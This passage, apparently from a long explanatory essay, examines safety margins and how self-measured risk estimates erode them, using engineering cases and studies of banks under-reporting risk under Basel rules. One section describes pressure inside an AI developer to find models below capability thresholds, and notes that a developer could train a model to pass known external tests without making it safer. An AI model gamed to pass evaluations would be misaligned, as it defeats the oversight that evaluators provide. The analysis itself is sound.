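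Mangano's published work with Giddings gave no such number and used a better method. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole could be dangerous only if it shed its electric charge, because cosmic rays had already proved harmless, and they gave a second argument that this was unlikely. If that failed too, they showed that such black holes would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the ways the previous one could fail. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments often share assumptions, which makes the gain smaller.

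A second argument reduces P(flawed), while a safety margin reduces P(harm | flawed) by limiting the damage when the argument fails. In the first example, a margin that cut the chance of harm given a flaw from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the total chance of harm from 11 in a million to 2 in a million. No refinement of the estimate could lower it that far.

### How large the margin should be

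Critics can object that a margin against the unknown has no principled size. Someone can always imagine a danger that exceeds it, and the two numbers about flaws in the formula are guesses. A designer can choose high numbers to get a thick structure or low numbers to get a cheap one.

Past surprises give some guidance on the size of hidden risk. Benjamin and colleagues, who put the typical ratio of hidden to known risk at four, also suggest how it varies with the system and the organisation that builds it. The last column below applies their ratios to a programme that accepts at most a 1-in-100 chance of loss.

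| Conditions | Hidden risk as a multiple of known risk | Highest acceptable calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or similar cycles, with risk levelled off | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure | about 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule | about 2 | 1 in 300 |
| The same, but cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 1 in 500 |
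| Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond existing knowledge | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

Under these guidelines, a programme can justify a smaller margin by operating the system and fixing what goes wrong, but not by producing a more detailed calculation.

The evidence behind the ratios is limited. Using later knowledge, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the Space Shuttle's risk before its 25th flight, in which Challenger was destroyed, was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown then. For nuclear power, they compare a 1975 study that predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation with the three accidents that had happened in about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012, roughly four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 percent. But the study was about American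 reactors, and the count is worldwide, including Chernobyl.

The size of a margin should also depend on how much harm an error would do. Ord and colleagues note that an additional 1-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same additional chance of a house fire does not. For the LHC, they suppose for illustration that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time, so the total probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

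Hansson tests the idea on an imaginary unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that it will almost certainly never sink, so lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. He argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be disastrous. The possibility of error always strengthens the case for lifeboats, but whether it justifies them depends on the numbers. Suppose the $1 billion figure assumes a 1-in-a-million chance of sinking. With the flaw probabilities used above, the chance rises to 11 in a million and the cost falls to about $90 million per life, which is still very expensive. If a flawed analysis would mean a 1-in-10 chance of sinking instead of 1 in 100, the cost falls to about $10 million per life.

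Hansson accepts that reserves have disadvantages. Trees with thick trunks survive more storms, but taller, thinner trees can outcompete them for light.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, people could use an invented catastrophe to forbid almost anything. It replies that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues give a more general answer. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, they argue, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it, and the two remote possibilities cancel. This answer works only where the danger is equally likely either way. It doesn't cover running a particle collider or using a thinner beam, because each could plausibly cause harm in some way that not doing so would not.

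### Margins that do not meet the danger

As the forgotten bolt showed, extra strength helps only if the danger acts on the part that was strengthened. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically guards against one mechanism of failure, so a part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. Engineers can't choose a factor for a mechanism they don't know about. In 1940, wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge apart, and spare capacity for heavier traffic did not protect it. A larger margin may also create a new danger, for example when a thicker deck puts more weight on the foundations. The thesis *Is it safe?* counts such countervailing risks among the problems with safety factors.

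This objection shows the limits of safety factors, but it is weaker against other kinds of margin. Protection that limits harm covers more unknown causes than protection against a single cause. Lifeboats help whether a ship hits ice, catches fire or has a badly welded hull, if it sinks slowly enough. Keeping ships further from the Castle Bravo nuclear test would have reduced their exposure, whatever made the yield higher than predicted.

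Benjamin and colleagues found the same difference between broad and narrow protection in how organisations respond to accidents. After falling foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia, NASA began to photograph each shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair damage. The inspections also caught damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, engineers redesigned control-room displays to make many kinds of fault easier to diagnose. Narrower fixes would have dealt only with the accidents that had just happened. A developer or regulator who proposes to cut a margin should therefore ask how many different dangers it covers as well as how large it is.

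### Complacency

A margin can also encourage people to take more risk. Hansson cites research showing that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, which used up some of the extra safety. The Titanic's builders divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed this made the ship unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died when it sank.

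Success can also make a safety margin look larger than it is, because a flight that returns safely can look like evidence of a large margin even if it came close to disaster. NASA knew before the two shuttle accidents that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail and that foam could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates of risk largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor checking of the models.

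The problem is harder to see in buildings. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and they generally don't know its real reserve of strength because most structures never collapse. They know much more about pipes and spillways, whose performance they can observe. A large margin can therefore hide mistakes that a smaller one would have exposed, sometimes through a collapse.

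People who want to keep margins can answer that engineers should monitor how much of the margin a system uses. If cracks or unexpected movements appear, engineers can investigate before anything fails. Measurement is then a reason to trust the margin, which fits Doorn and Hansson's view that the two approaches complement each other. This answer works less well for drivers, who change their behaviour after the engineers have finished because they know their brakes are better.

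### What should happen if this view is right

If two designs have the same calculated risk but one has a much smaller margin, the case for cutting margins implies that they will fail equally often. The case for keeping margins implies that the design with the smaller margin will fail more often, and that the extra failures will come mainly from causes the calculation left out. After only a few accidents, investigators can check whether the calculation included the causes, long before there are enough failures to compare the two designs' rates.

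The two views also differ on what happens when measurement improves but the margin stays the same. If the calculation covers nearly every danger, the actual failure rate should keep falling with the calculated risk. If it leaves out important dangers, the actual rate should level off, as the total did at about 10 in a million in the table, and the gap between the calculated and actual rates should widen.

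Operating experience should be a better predictor of which margin cuts are safe than the precision of the risk estimate. A cut should do little harm in a system that has run for years and whose operators have fixed each hidden fault as it appeared. The same cut should lead to more surprises in a new system, even if the risk estimate is equally precise.

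## The case that margins erode when the measurer gains from a low reading

When the required protection depends on a measurement, whoever pays for the protection saves money if the reading is low. On this view, that motive biases the estimate, and more precise instruments don't remove it, though they do reduce the scatter in the readings. People who want to cut margins and people who want to keep them both tend to assume instead that whoever takes the measurement wants the right answer.

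### How a bias uses up the margin

In the running example, an estimate 5 units too low raises the chance of failure to 1 in 240 with the old margin and to 1 in 65 with the reset one. Both margins shrink by 5 units, but the standard deviation of the combined error was about 11 before the instruments improved and about 5 afterwards. The loss is therefore roughly half a standard deviation in the first case and nearly a whole one in the second. If the estimate is 10 units too low, the chances are about 1 in 70 and 1 in 9.

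A measurer who gains from a low reading is still tempted to produce one even if the margin is never cut. If the required protection is the estimate plus 34.5, a reading 5 units lower reduces the requirement by 5 units. The temptation disappears only when protection doesn't depend on the reading, as with a fixed requirement or a floor that is already in force.

Whether precision makes failure more likely depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose an engineer has five equally good estimates with independent errors and submits the lowest. The estimates are far apart with crude instruments and nearly agree with precise ones. The chance of failure is about 1 in 200 with the crude instruments and the old margin, and about 1 in 350 with the precise instruments and the reset margin. Better measurement helps here because it leaves the engineer less room to choose. It doesn't help if the bias stays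 the same size while the reported error shrinks, for example because the engineer always leaves out the same awkward fact.

Precision also makes a constant bias easier to catch, provided that someone independent takes readings too. An inspector comparing their own readings with the engineer's would need about 32 pairs from the crude instruments to detect a 5-unit understatement at two standard errors, but only two pairs from the precise ones.

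### Two banks, one borrower

The most detailed evidence comes from German banks. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators set a minimum for it. Under the older approach, a loan to a firm without a credit rating had a fixed risk weight of 100 percent, so the whole unsecured loan counted when the bank calculated its required capital. From 2007, a bank could instead use an internal model, if its supervisor approved, to estimate the chance that the borrower would default within a year. A formula converts that estimate into a risk weight, so a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold.

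*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, Journal of Finance, 2022) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use internal models, and those 45 held about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During that period, each of these banks reported default estimates for all its loans, but the estimates affected its capital only for the portfolios already approved.

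The comparison works because the estimate is about the firm rather than the loan. A firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them, so two banks assessing the same firm in the same year should reach similar figures. Behn and colleagues compared about 51,000 loan records from 2008 to 2012 for firms that borrowed both from a bank already using its estimates to set capital and from one still waiting for approval to do so. The estimates were 29 percent lower where they set capital, and still 22 percent lower after allowing for differences between banks in each year.

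That gap alone doesn't show which estimates were wrong, since the banks awaiting approval could have been too pessimistic. Actual defaults among all the 45 banks' loans help answer this.

| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

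The estimates used to set capital were too low by about 0.8 percentage points, or nearly a third of the true rate. They were too low in each of the five years, which included both a downturn and a recovery. The other estimates were somewhat too high overall, which explains part of the difference between the two groups but not why the first group fell below actual defaults.

The approved models were slightly better than the models awaiting approval at distinguishing firms that later defaulted from firms that did not. The banks therefore had better information about which borrowers were riskier, yet reported a level of risk that was too low. This pattern fits bias better than imprecision.

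### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew some loans were riskier than they reported. For the same firm in the same year, banks charged between 1 and 2 percentage points more on loans whose risk estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the register did not record interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, and the comparison within firms uses only 1,677 records.

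Under-reporting was also greater where it saved more capital. Behn and colleagues took the loans whose risk estimates determined capital requirements and divided them into four equal groups by estimated chance of default. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate saves much more than the same cut in a high one.

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
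|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed €80.3 billion of capital against the unsecured part of these loans instead of €45.6 billion. About 70 percent of the €34.7 billion shortfall was in the group that looked safest. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital to spare reported lower estimates, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income.

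The bias could have arisen without anyone altering the books. Banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved into an approved portfolio, but the bias appeared in new lending. Estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. Behn and colleagues found no such difference among loans whose estimates did not count towards capital requirements. They suggest that banks may have had less reason to record unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, which a model can use but a supervisor can't easily check.

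Low estimates could also arise without any intent to understate risk. If several banks assess a firm, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so its estimate is the one that enters the register. This resembles the engineer who submits the lowest of five estimates, except that competition selects the estimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think the higher interest rates show that the banks were aware of the risk. They don't accuse the banks of fraud. The distinction matters little for the safety margin, because the bank holds too little capital either way.

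More sophisticated measurement left the banks with at least as much discretion. In the advanced version of the approach, a bank also estimates how much it would lose if a borrower defaulted, a figure the regulator supplies in the basic version. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights and higher actual losses. This comparison uses simple averages because there were too few suitable cases for the stricter within-firm test.

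### Why supervisors could miss it

A supervisor who checks one model at a time sees far fewer loans than Behn and colleagues did. Suppose a portfolio has 500 loans with an estimated default rate of 1.76 percent and a true rate of 2.59 percent. The supervisor expects about 9 defaults in a year and sees about 13. Even if the estimate were right, chance would produce 13 or more defaults about one year in nine. In practice this would happen more often, because defaults tend to cluster in bad years. The supervisor would need several years of data, or many portfolios at once, to be confident that the model was biased. German supervisors also had hundreds of models to examine and did not see the interest rates.

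The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), which draws on data from more than 100 major banks, describes considerable variation in the average risk-weighted value of their assets. This variation isn't by itself evidence of under-reporting, because a bank that lends to safer firms should have lower risk weights. To find a bias, researchers have to compare estimates of the same risk, or compare estimates with what happened later.

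### Under-reporting outside Germany

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the default estimates that fifteen banks reported to American supervisors between 2010 and 2013 for large loans that several banks had funded together. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same loans. Estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third, although these magnitudes come from a preliminary version of the study.

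Plosser and Santos found that the link between capital and risk estimates remained when they followed each bank over time. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some banks are more optimistic, and so hold less capital and report less risk. The estimates of poorly capitalised banks also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks left out information they used to set prices.

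Behn and colleagues expected banks to under-report risk most on safe loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected more under-reporting on risky loans, because there a bank has to cut the estimate further to save the same amount. Each team found the pattern it expected. Both may be right, since one study compared estimates with defaults and the other compared them with what other banks reported. But researchers can predict opposite patterns from the same incentive, which makes these tests less decisive than they look. The finding that banks short of capital report less risk is firmer, because it appears in both studies.

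The pattern also appears in trading, where estimates can be checked against outcomes within a day. Banks estimate a "value at risk", a loss that they should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, and regulators multiply it by at least three to set the required capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large American, European and Canadian banks' losses exceeded their estimates between 2002 and 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, accurate estimates should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average over the whole period was 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

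Volatile markets could explain much of that rise, so Begley and colleagues removed the shocks common to all the banks in each quarter. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than twice the usual number.

A bank with a poor model might also lose capital and suffer breaches at the same time, without hiding anything. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the rule that a bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. After the fifth breach, a bank has less to lose from another. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, although a bank with five may have had a somewhat worse model all along. The effect of low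 capital was also stronger when the financial system was under stress, so the estimates were least reliable when banks most needed their margins.

### Pressure inside an AI company

AI developers also test their own systems. The earlier safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the revision of Anthropic's. In February 2026, he said he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards for the next thresholds ready in time without pausing development or slowing it severely. A finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company.

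Karnofsky wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

His account is evidence of a motive, but not of biased results. He cited the pressure as one reason for a change he had pushed for and was defending, but the admission also reflects badly on his employer. His judgement that the pressure led to no unreasonable calls is harder to assess. In the German data, a default estimate that was 22 percent too low would have looked reasonable for any one firm, and the bias was visible only across thousands of loans. Nobody has a comparable set of AI tests that includes, for the same model, both results that have consequences for the developer and results that don't.

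One earlier decision went against the pressure to find that risk is low. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could no longer make an adequate case that the risk of misuse was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company accepted this unwelcome conclusion when the protections it had to apply were demanding but achievable, which fits his claim that the pressure grows with the burden a finding would impose.

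### Changing the stakes or changing the measurer

One remedy is to punish low readings that turn out to be wrong. Plosser and Santos cite a result from the economics of law enforcement: people report honestly only if the expected punishment for hiding something exceeds what they lose by reporting it. If a low reading saves a bank €10 million and the supervisor has a 1-in-5 chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed €50 million. Begley and colleagues explain that this deters a weak bank least, because the bank needs the capital now and the penalty comes later, when the bank may have recovered or the supervisor may have missed the problem. The supervisor also needs an outcome to check the reading against. A trading desk has a profit or loss every day, but an AI developer that underestimates a dangerous capability may get no clear evidence of the mistake until someone uses the model to cause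 harm.

Karnofsky's remedy is to lower the stakes of a high reading. Anthropic's revised policy drops the implied promise to pause on its own and has the company publish reports on the level of risk, whatever it is. He expects honesty to be easier when a high reading doesn't automatically have drastic consequences. But weaker consequences also provide less protection. In the running example, requiring only half a unit of protection for each unit of measured danger halves the saving from a low reading, but it also adds only 5 units of protection when the actual danger rises by 10. A company also still has some motive to report low risk, since publishing a high reading can embarrass it or alarm its customers.

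The opposite remedy keeps the consequences but has someone other than the developer do the measuring. The banking studies give it some support. Behn and colleagues found less under-reporting for the few German firms that had an outside credit rating, which gave supervisors something to compare with the bank's estimate. Plosser and Santos found the link between low capital and low estimates mainly among privately held firms, where banks have more discretion.

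Behn and colleagues nevertheless doubt that models run by supervisors would have solved the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. A bank that can't change the supervisor's model can still look for borrowers whose risk the model underestimates. Similarly, a developer could train an AI model to do well on an outside evaluator's known tests without making it any safer. An evaluator who depends on the developer for fees or access also has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

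The two remedies are compatible, and Anthropic's revised policy also moves towards external review. An outside evaluator is most useful where a high reading still has consequences, because the developer's own reading is least trustworthy there.

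## Bank capital after banks began to measure their own risk

Until the late 1990s, international rules set a bank's required capital with a few fixed percentages. The Basel Committee then let banks use their own models, first for trading losses and, from the end of 2006, for losses on loans. Regulators worked out in advance how far required capital would fall, so in banking the new measurement almost certainly led to the cut. It is harder to tell whether the cut made banks less safe, because a financial crisis began before most of it had taken effect.

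### One mortgage under two sets of rules

In the 1988 accord, known as Basel I, the Basel Committee used only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. It gave home loans a weight of 50 percent because their losses had been very low in most countries. For a €200,000 mortgage on a house that the borrower lived in, a bank therefore needed capital equal to 8 percent of half the loan, or €8,000, whether or not the borrower had a secure job.

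Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks choose between two versions of the rules. In the standardised version, regulators still set the weights, and *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008) gives the new weight for home loans as 35 percent. In the other, banks put estimates from their internal models into a formula.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that formula. For a mortgage, the capital per euro lent is:

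capital = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

PD is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank then loses. N turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy, and the Committee set it at 0.15 for mortgages. G(0.999) is 3.09, the multiplier for a 1-in-1,000 target in the earlier examples.

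Suppose the bank estimates a PD of 0.5 percent and an LGD of 25 percent. The long expression in brackets gives the share of such borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, which is 6.7 percent. The bank would lose a quarter of each defaulted loan, or an average of about €3,370 for every mortgage in the portfolio. It should already have set aside €250 for ordinary losses (0.5 percent of 25 percent of €200,000). Capital has to cover the remaining €3,118. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the rules, gives this result as a risk weight of 19.49 percent.

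| Rule | Risk weight | Amount that counts | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | €100,000 | €8,000 |
| Basel II, standardised | 35% | €70,000 | €5,600 |
| Basel II, bank's own estimates | 19.49% | €38,980 | €3,118 |

The new measurement cut the capital required for this loan by 61 percent, but it would have raised the requirement for a riskier one. With a PD of 5 percent and the same LGD, the risk weight is 82.35 percent and the bank needs about €13,200 of capital. The two sets of rules require roughly the same capital when the PD is a little over 2 percent.

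Some of the old margin survived in the formula. The Committee chose the 1-in-1,000 standard partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and in the model itself. It also wanted to allow for Tier 2 capital, which absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money. By the formula, if the true PD in a large portfolio of these mortgages is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the chance that losses exceed the capital and provisions rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 140. If falling house prices also push the LGD to 35 percent, the chance rises to about 1 in 50.

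If regulators would have accepted 1 in 100, banks could therefore understate the PD by slightly more than half and still meet that standard. A similar calculation for company loans suggests that the German banks' under-reporting was within this margin on average, but far exceeded it for the loans that looked safest.

The formula also ignores how concentrated a bank's lending is, because the Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, so that the rule would be workable in many countries. A bank with all its mortgages in one mining town gets the same weights as a bank that lends across a continent. The Committee calibrated the formula for well-diversified banks and left less diversified banks and their supervisors to add capital for concentration. The Committee also assumed that the state of the economy and borrowers' individual luck both follow the bell curve.

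### Three times the bank's own estimate

The first rule to use banks' own models had a more visible safety margin. By the end of 1997, a bank could base its capital for trading on its own estimate of value at risk over ten trading days. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets the required capital at three times the average of this estimate over the previous 60 business days, or at the previous day's estimate if that is higher. A bank whose value at risk averages €10 million normally needs €30 million of capital.

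Some banks had objected that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee replied that capital had to cover losses that build up over a long bad period, and that the models had weaknesses:

- Large price movements are more common than the bell curve predicts.
- The past can be a poor guide, because volatility and the correlations between markets can change abruptly.
- Most estimates use positions at the end of the day and miss trading within it.
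- Models can't adequately capture exceptional events.
- Many models value complex instruments, such as options, with simplified methods.

This is close to Hansson's list of what a safety factor covers, and the Committee made the same argument for keeping one. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* says the advantage of a multiplier is that it provides a cushion against rare or unprecedented events without requiring banks to model them.

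But a multiplier is a flawed protection against what the model misses, because the margin it adds shrinks with the model's estimate. Suppose the bank's value at risk falls from €10 million to €5 million after a calm year. Required capital falls from €30 million to €15 million, so the margin above the estimate falls from €20 million to €10 million, even though none of the five weaknesses has become half as serious. The Committee knew that a short, calm period of data could produce a very low estimate, and it required at least one year of data to limit the problem, but a whole year can be calm. The trading losses that Begley and colleagues studied fit this pattern. They exceeded banks' estimates very few times before 2007 and many times in the three years that followed.

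Finer measurement reduced the capital requirement after the Committee changed its original proposal. In 1995 it had planned to make banks add up their risk estimates for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. After comments from the industry, it let banks allow for the fact that these markets don't all fall together, if supervisors were satisfied with the method. If a bank has a value at risk of €6 million in shares and €8 million in currencies, simple addition gives €14 million and a capital requirement of €42 million. If the two are uncorrelated, the combined value at risk is €10 million and the requirement is €30 million. The reduction is reasonable in normal times, but the justification for it disappears if the markets fall together in a crisis. The Committee had already listed abrupt changes in correlation as a weakness.

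In December 1996 the Basel Committee announced estimates, based on the actual portfolios of several major banks, that internal models generally produced a lower capital requirement than the standard method, even with the multiplier of three. The Committee kept the multiplier and considered the lower requirement an appropriate reward for diversifying and building sound models.

The rule for risks specific to one company's shares or bonds was more selective about which improvements to a model could reduce capital. In its *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, the Committee in effect applied a multiplier of four until a bank could demonstrate that its model captured defaults and other sudden events. The multiplier could then fall to three, which would reduce the required capital by €2 million on a specific-risk estimate of €2 million. To earn this reduction, the bank had to add missing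 risks to its model, and a more precise estimate of the risks already included was not enough. If later comparisons with actual losses revealed a serious deficiency, the multiplier could return to four.

### What regulators expected the loan rules to save

Before adopting Basel II, the Federal Reserve and three other American banking agencies asked 26 institutions to calculate their capital requirements under both the existing and the proposed rules. The agencies' *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reports that required capital would have fallen by 15.5 percent in aggregate and by 26 percent at the median institution. Required Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, would have fallen by 22 percent in aggregate and by 31 percent at the median.

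The breakdown by type of lending uses a slightly different measure, which includes the reserves banks set aside for expected losses. On that measure, the total fell by 12.5 percent.

| Type of risk | Change in required capital | Contribution to the total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit lines | −74.3% | −4.6 |
| Other residential mortgages | −61.4% | −6.8 |
| Loans to companies, banks and governments | −21.9% | −7.4 |
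| Credit cards | +66.0% | +4.0 |
| Operational risk | new requirement | +9.2 |

Operational risk means losses from causes such as fraud and failed computer systems. Basel I had no separate charge for it, so any protection banks had against it came from capital that the rules nominally assigned to loans. Without the new charge for operational risk, total required capital would have fallen by nearly 22 percent. Regulators cut a general margin while giving one of the dangers it had covered its own allowance, which is what people who favour smaller margins recommend.

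The changes for mortgages and credit cards also fit Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument about misplaced effort. Basel I had required only twice as much capital for an unsecured card balance as for a mortgage of the same size. The banks estimated a 4.5 percent annual chance of default and a 92 percent loss given default for card balances, compared with 1.4 percent and 18 percent for ordinary mortgages. If those estimates were right, much of the capital held against mortgages would have been better held against riskier loans such as card balances.

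The agencies could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that the finished rules would require. The study took place in 2004, when few borrowers were defaulting, and many banks had less than the five to seven years of data that Basel II required. Only a handful adjusted their loss estimates for a recession, as the rules also required, and then only for some loans. Other problems raised the capital estimates. Few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have reduced their requirements, and a few that lacked data used deliberately cautious figures.

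They did find that requirements for some types of loan could rise or fall by 20 percent or more between good and bad times. If a bank needs 84.5 where it used to need 100, and its requirement then rises by 20 percent in a recession, it needs about 101. On that reading, Basel II would have lowered the requirement only in good years, just before the losses arrived, and then required banks to find more capital when it was hardest to raise.

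The agencies also asked some of the banks about identical risks. Capital requirements for the same large corporate loans, which several banks had funded together, varied significantly and were consistently lower at certain banks. Mortgages with the same credit score, loan-to-value ratio, and age also received materially different amounts of capital. Differences in data and method mattered more than differences in what the banks had lent. Because this was a trial run, no bank saved capital by reporting a low figure, so the disagreement must have had causes besides the motive that the German data revealed.

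The agencies acknowledged in their report that such results would raise concerns in a working system. They had already slowed the introduction of Basel II, added safeguards and decided to keep the existing American limit on borrowing relative to total assets. The 15.5 percent projection therefore did not come true before the crisis, and American banks entered 2008 under loan rules derived from Basel I.

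Outside the United States, the Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) found smaller reductions for big banks. It covered 31 countries and also used some of the American data. In the Group of Ten, whose members are large industrial economies, required capital fell by an average of 6.8 percent for large international banks and 11.3 percent for smaller ones. Mortgages were again the main cause. For the few smaller banks that supplied figures for the advanced version of the internal-model approach, required capital fell by an average of 26.7 percent.

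These figures include a scaling factor of 1.06 on the credit-risk part of the calculation, which the American study left out. With it, the mortgage above would need about €3,300 instead of €3,118. Removing the factor would have increased the large banks' reduction from 6.8 percent, but to less than the roughly 12 percent that would have resulted if it had applied to the entire requirement.

The Committee had added the factor in 2004 to offset a late change in the rules that would otherwise have lowered total capital. It chose 1.06 using results from a study done in 2002, when the economy was weaker. By 2006 the same formulas gave lower requirements, partly because conditions had improved, but the Committee couldn't say how much of the fall this explained. It left the factor at 1.06 and expected supervisors to make sure banks kept enough capital through the economic cycle.

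The Committee also intended the internal-model approaches to require less capital, so that banks would have an incentive to improve their measurement. Among large banks that calculated their requirements both ways, the basic internal-model approach required 13.3 percent less capital than the standardised one. Moving from the basic to the advanced version lowered the requirement by another 5.1 percent. Finkel used the same reasoning to object to rules under which a new test can never lower an estimate. Under the capital rules, however, a bank could also lower its requirement with a new model that was more optimistic but no better.

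### Which ratio identified the banks that failed

If risk weights measure risk well, banks with more capital relative to their risk-weighted assets should have survived the crisis more often. Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested this in a speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, using about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if the authorities wound it up or a government had to intervene, which gave 37 failures.

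Haldane and Madouros compared the Basel ratio, which divides Tier 1 capital by risk-weighted assets, with the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and so counts a government bond the same as a risky loan. Before the crisis, the Basel ratios of the banks that later failed were not significantly different from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a gap that chance would produce less than 1 time in 100. When both ratios were in one statistical model, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure, even after they controlled for economic growth and credit. The market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets predicted failure better than either ratio, with about ten times the explanatory power of the Basel ratio.

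Their explanation is that complicated rules rely on too many estimates. A bank could calculate its Basel I ratio with pen and paper, but a large bank using internal models might need several million parameters, often estimated from 20 to 30 years of data for loans and less than five years for trading. A model with so many parameters can closely fit chance patterns in past data and then predict badly.

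The result reversed for smaller banks. Among 8,500 insured American banks, 442 of which failed from 2007 onwards, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio didn't do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk may be easier to measure at a small regional bank than at a global one. Alternatively, they suggest, the minimum leverage ratio that American banks already faced may have encouraged them to take risks that showed up only in the weighted ratio.

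The economist José De Gregorio replied at the same conference in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). He agreed with the spirit of the speech but thought the leverage ratio had done better mainly because most regulators had not limited it. Banks adjust to meet whatever ratio the regulator uses, so that ratio stops distinguishing safe banks from risky ones.

Suppose two banks each have €8 billion of capital and lend as much as an 8 percent risk-weighted capital ratio allows. One lends €100 billion to companies, at a risk weight of 100 percent. The other lends €200 billion in mortgages, at a weight of 50 percent. Their weighted ratios are identical, but their leverage ratios are 8 and 4 percent. If mortgages turn out to be riskier than the weights assume, only the leverage ratio will have shown that the mortgage lender had a thinner margin. If the regulator instead required a leverage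 ratio of 4 percent, both banks would lend €200 billion and have identical leverage ratios. Only their weighted ratios would differ, at 4 percent for the corporate lender and 8 percent for the mortgage lender.

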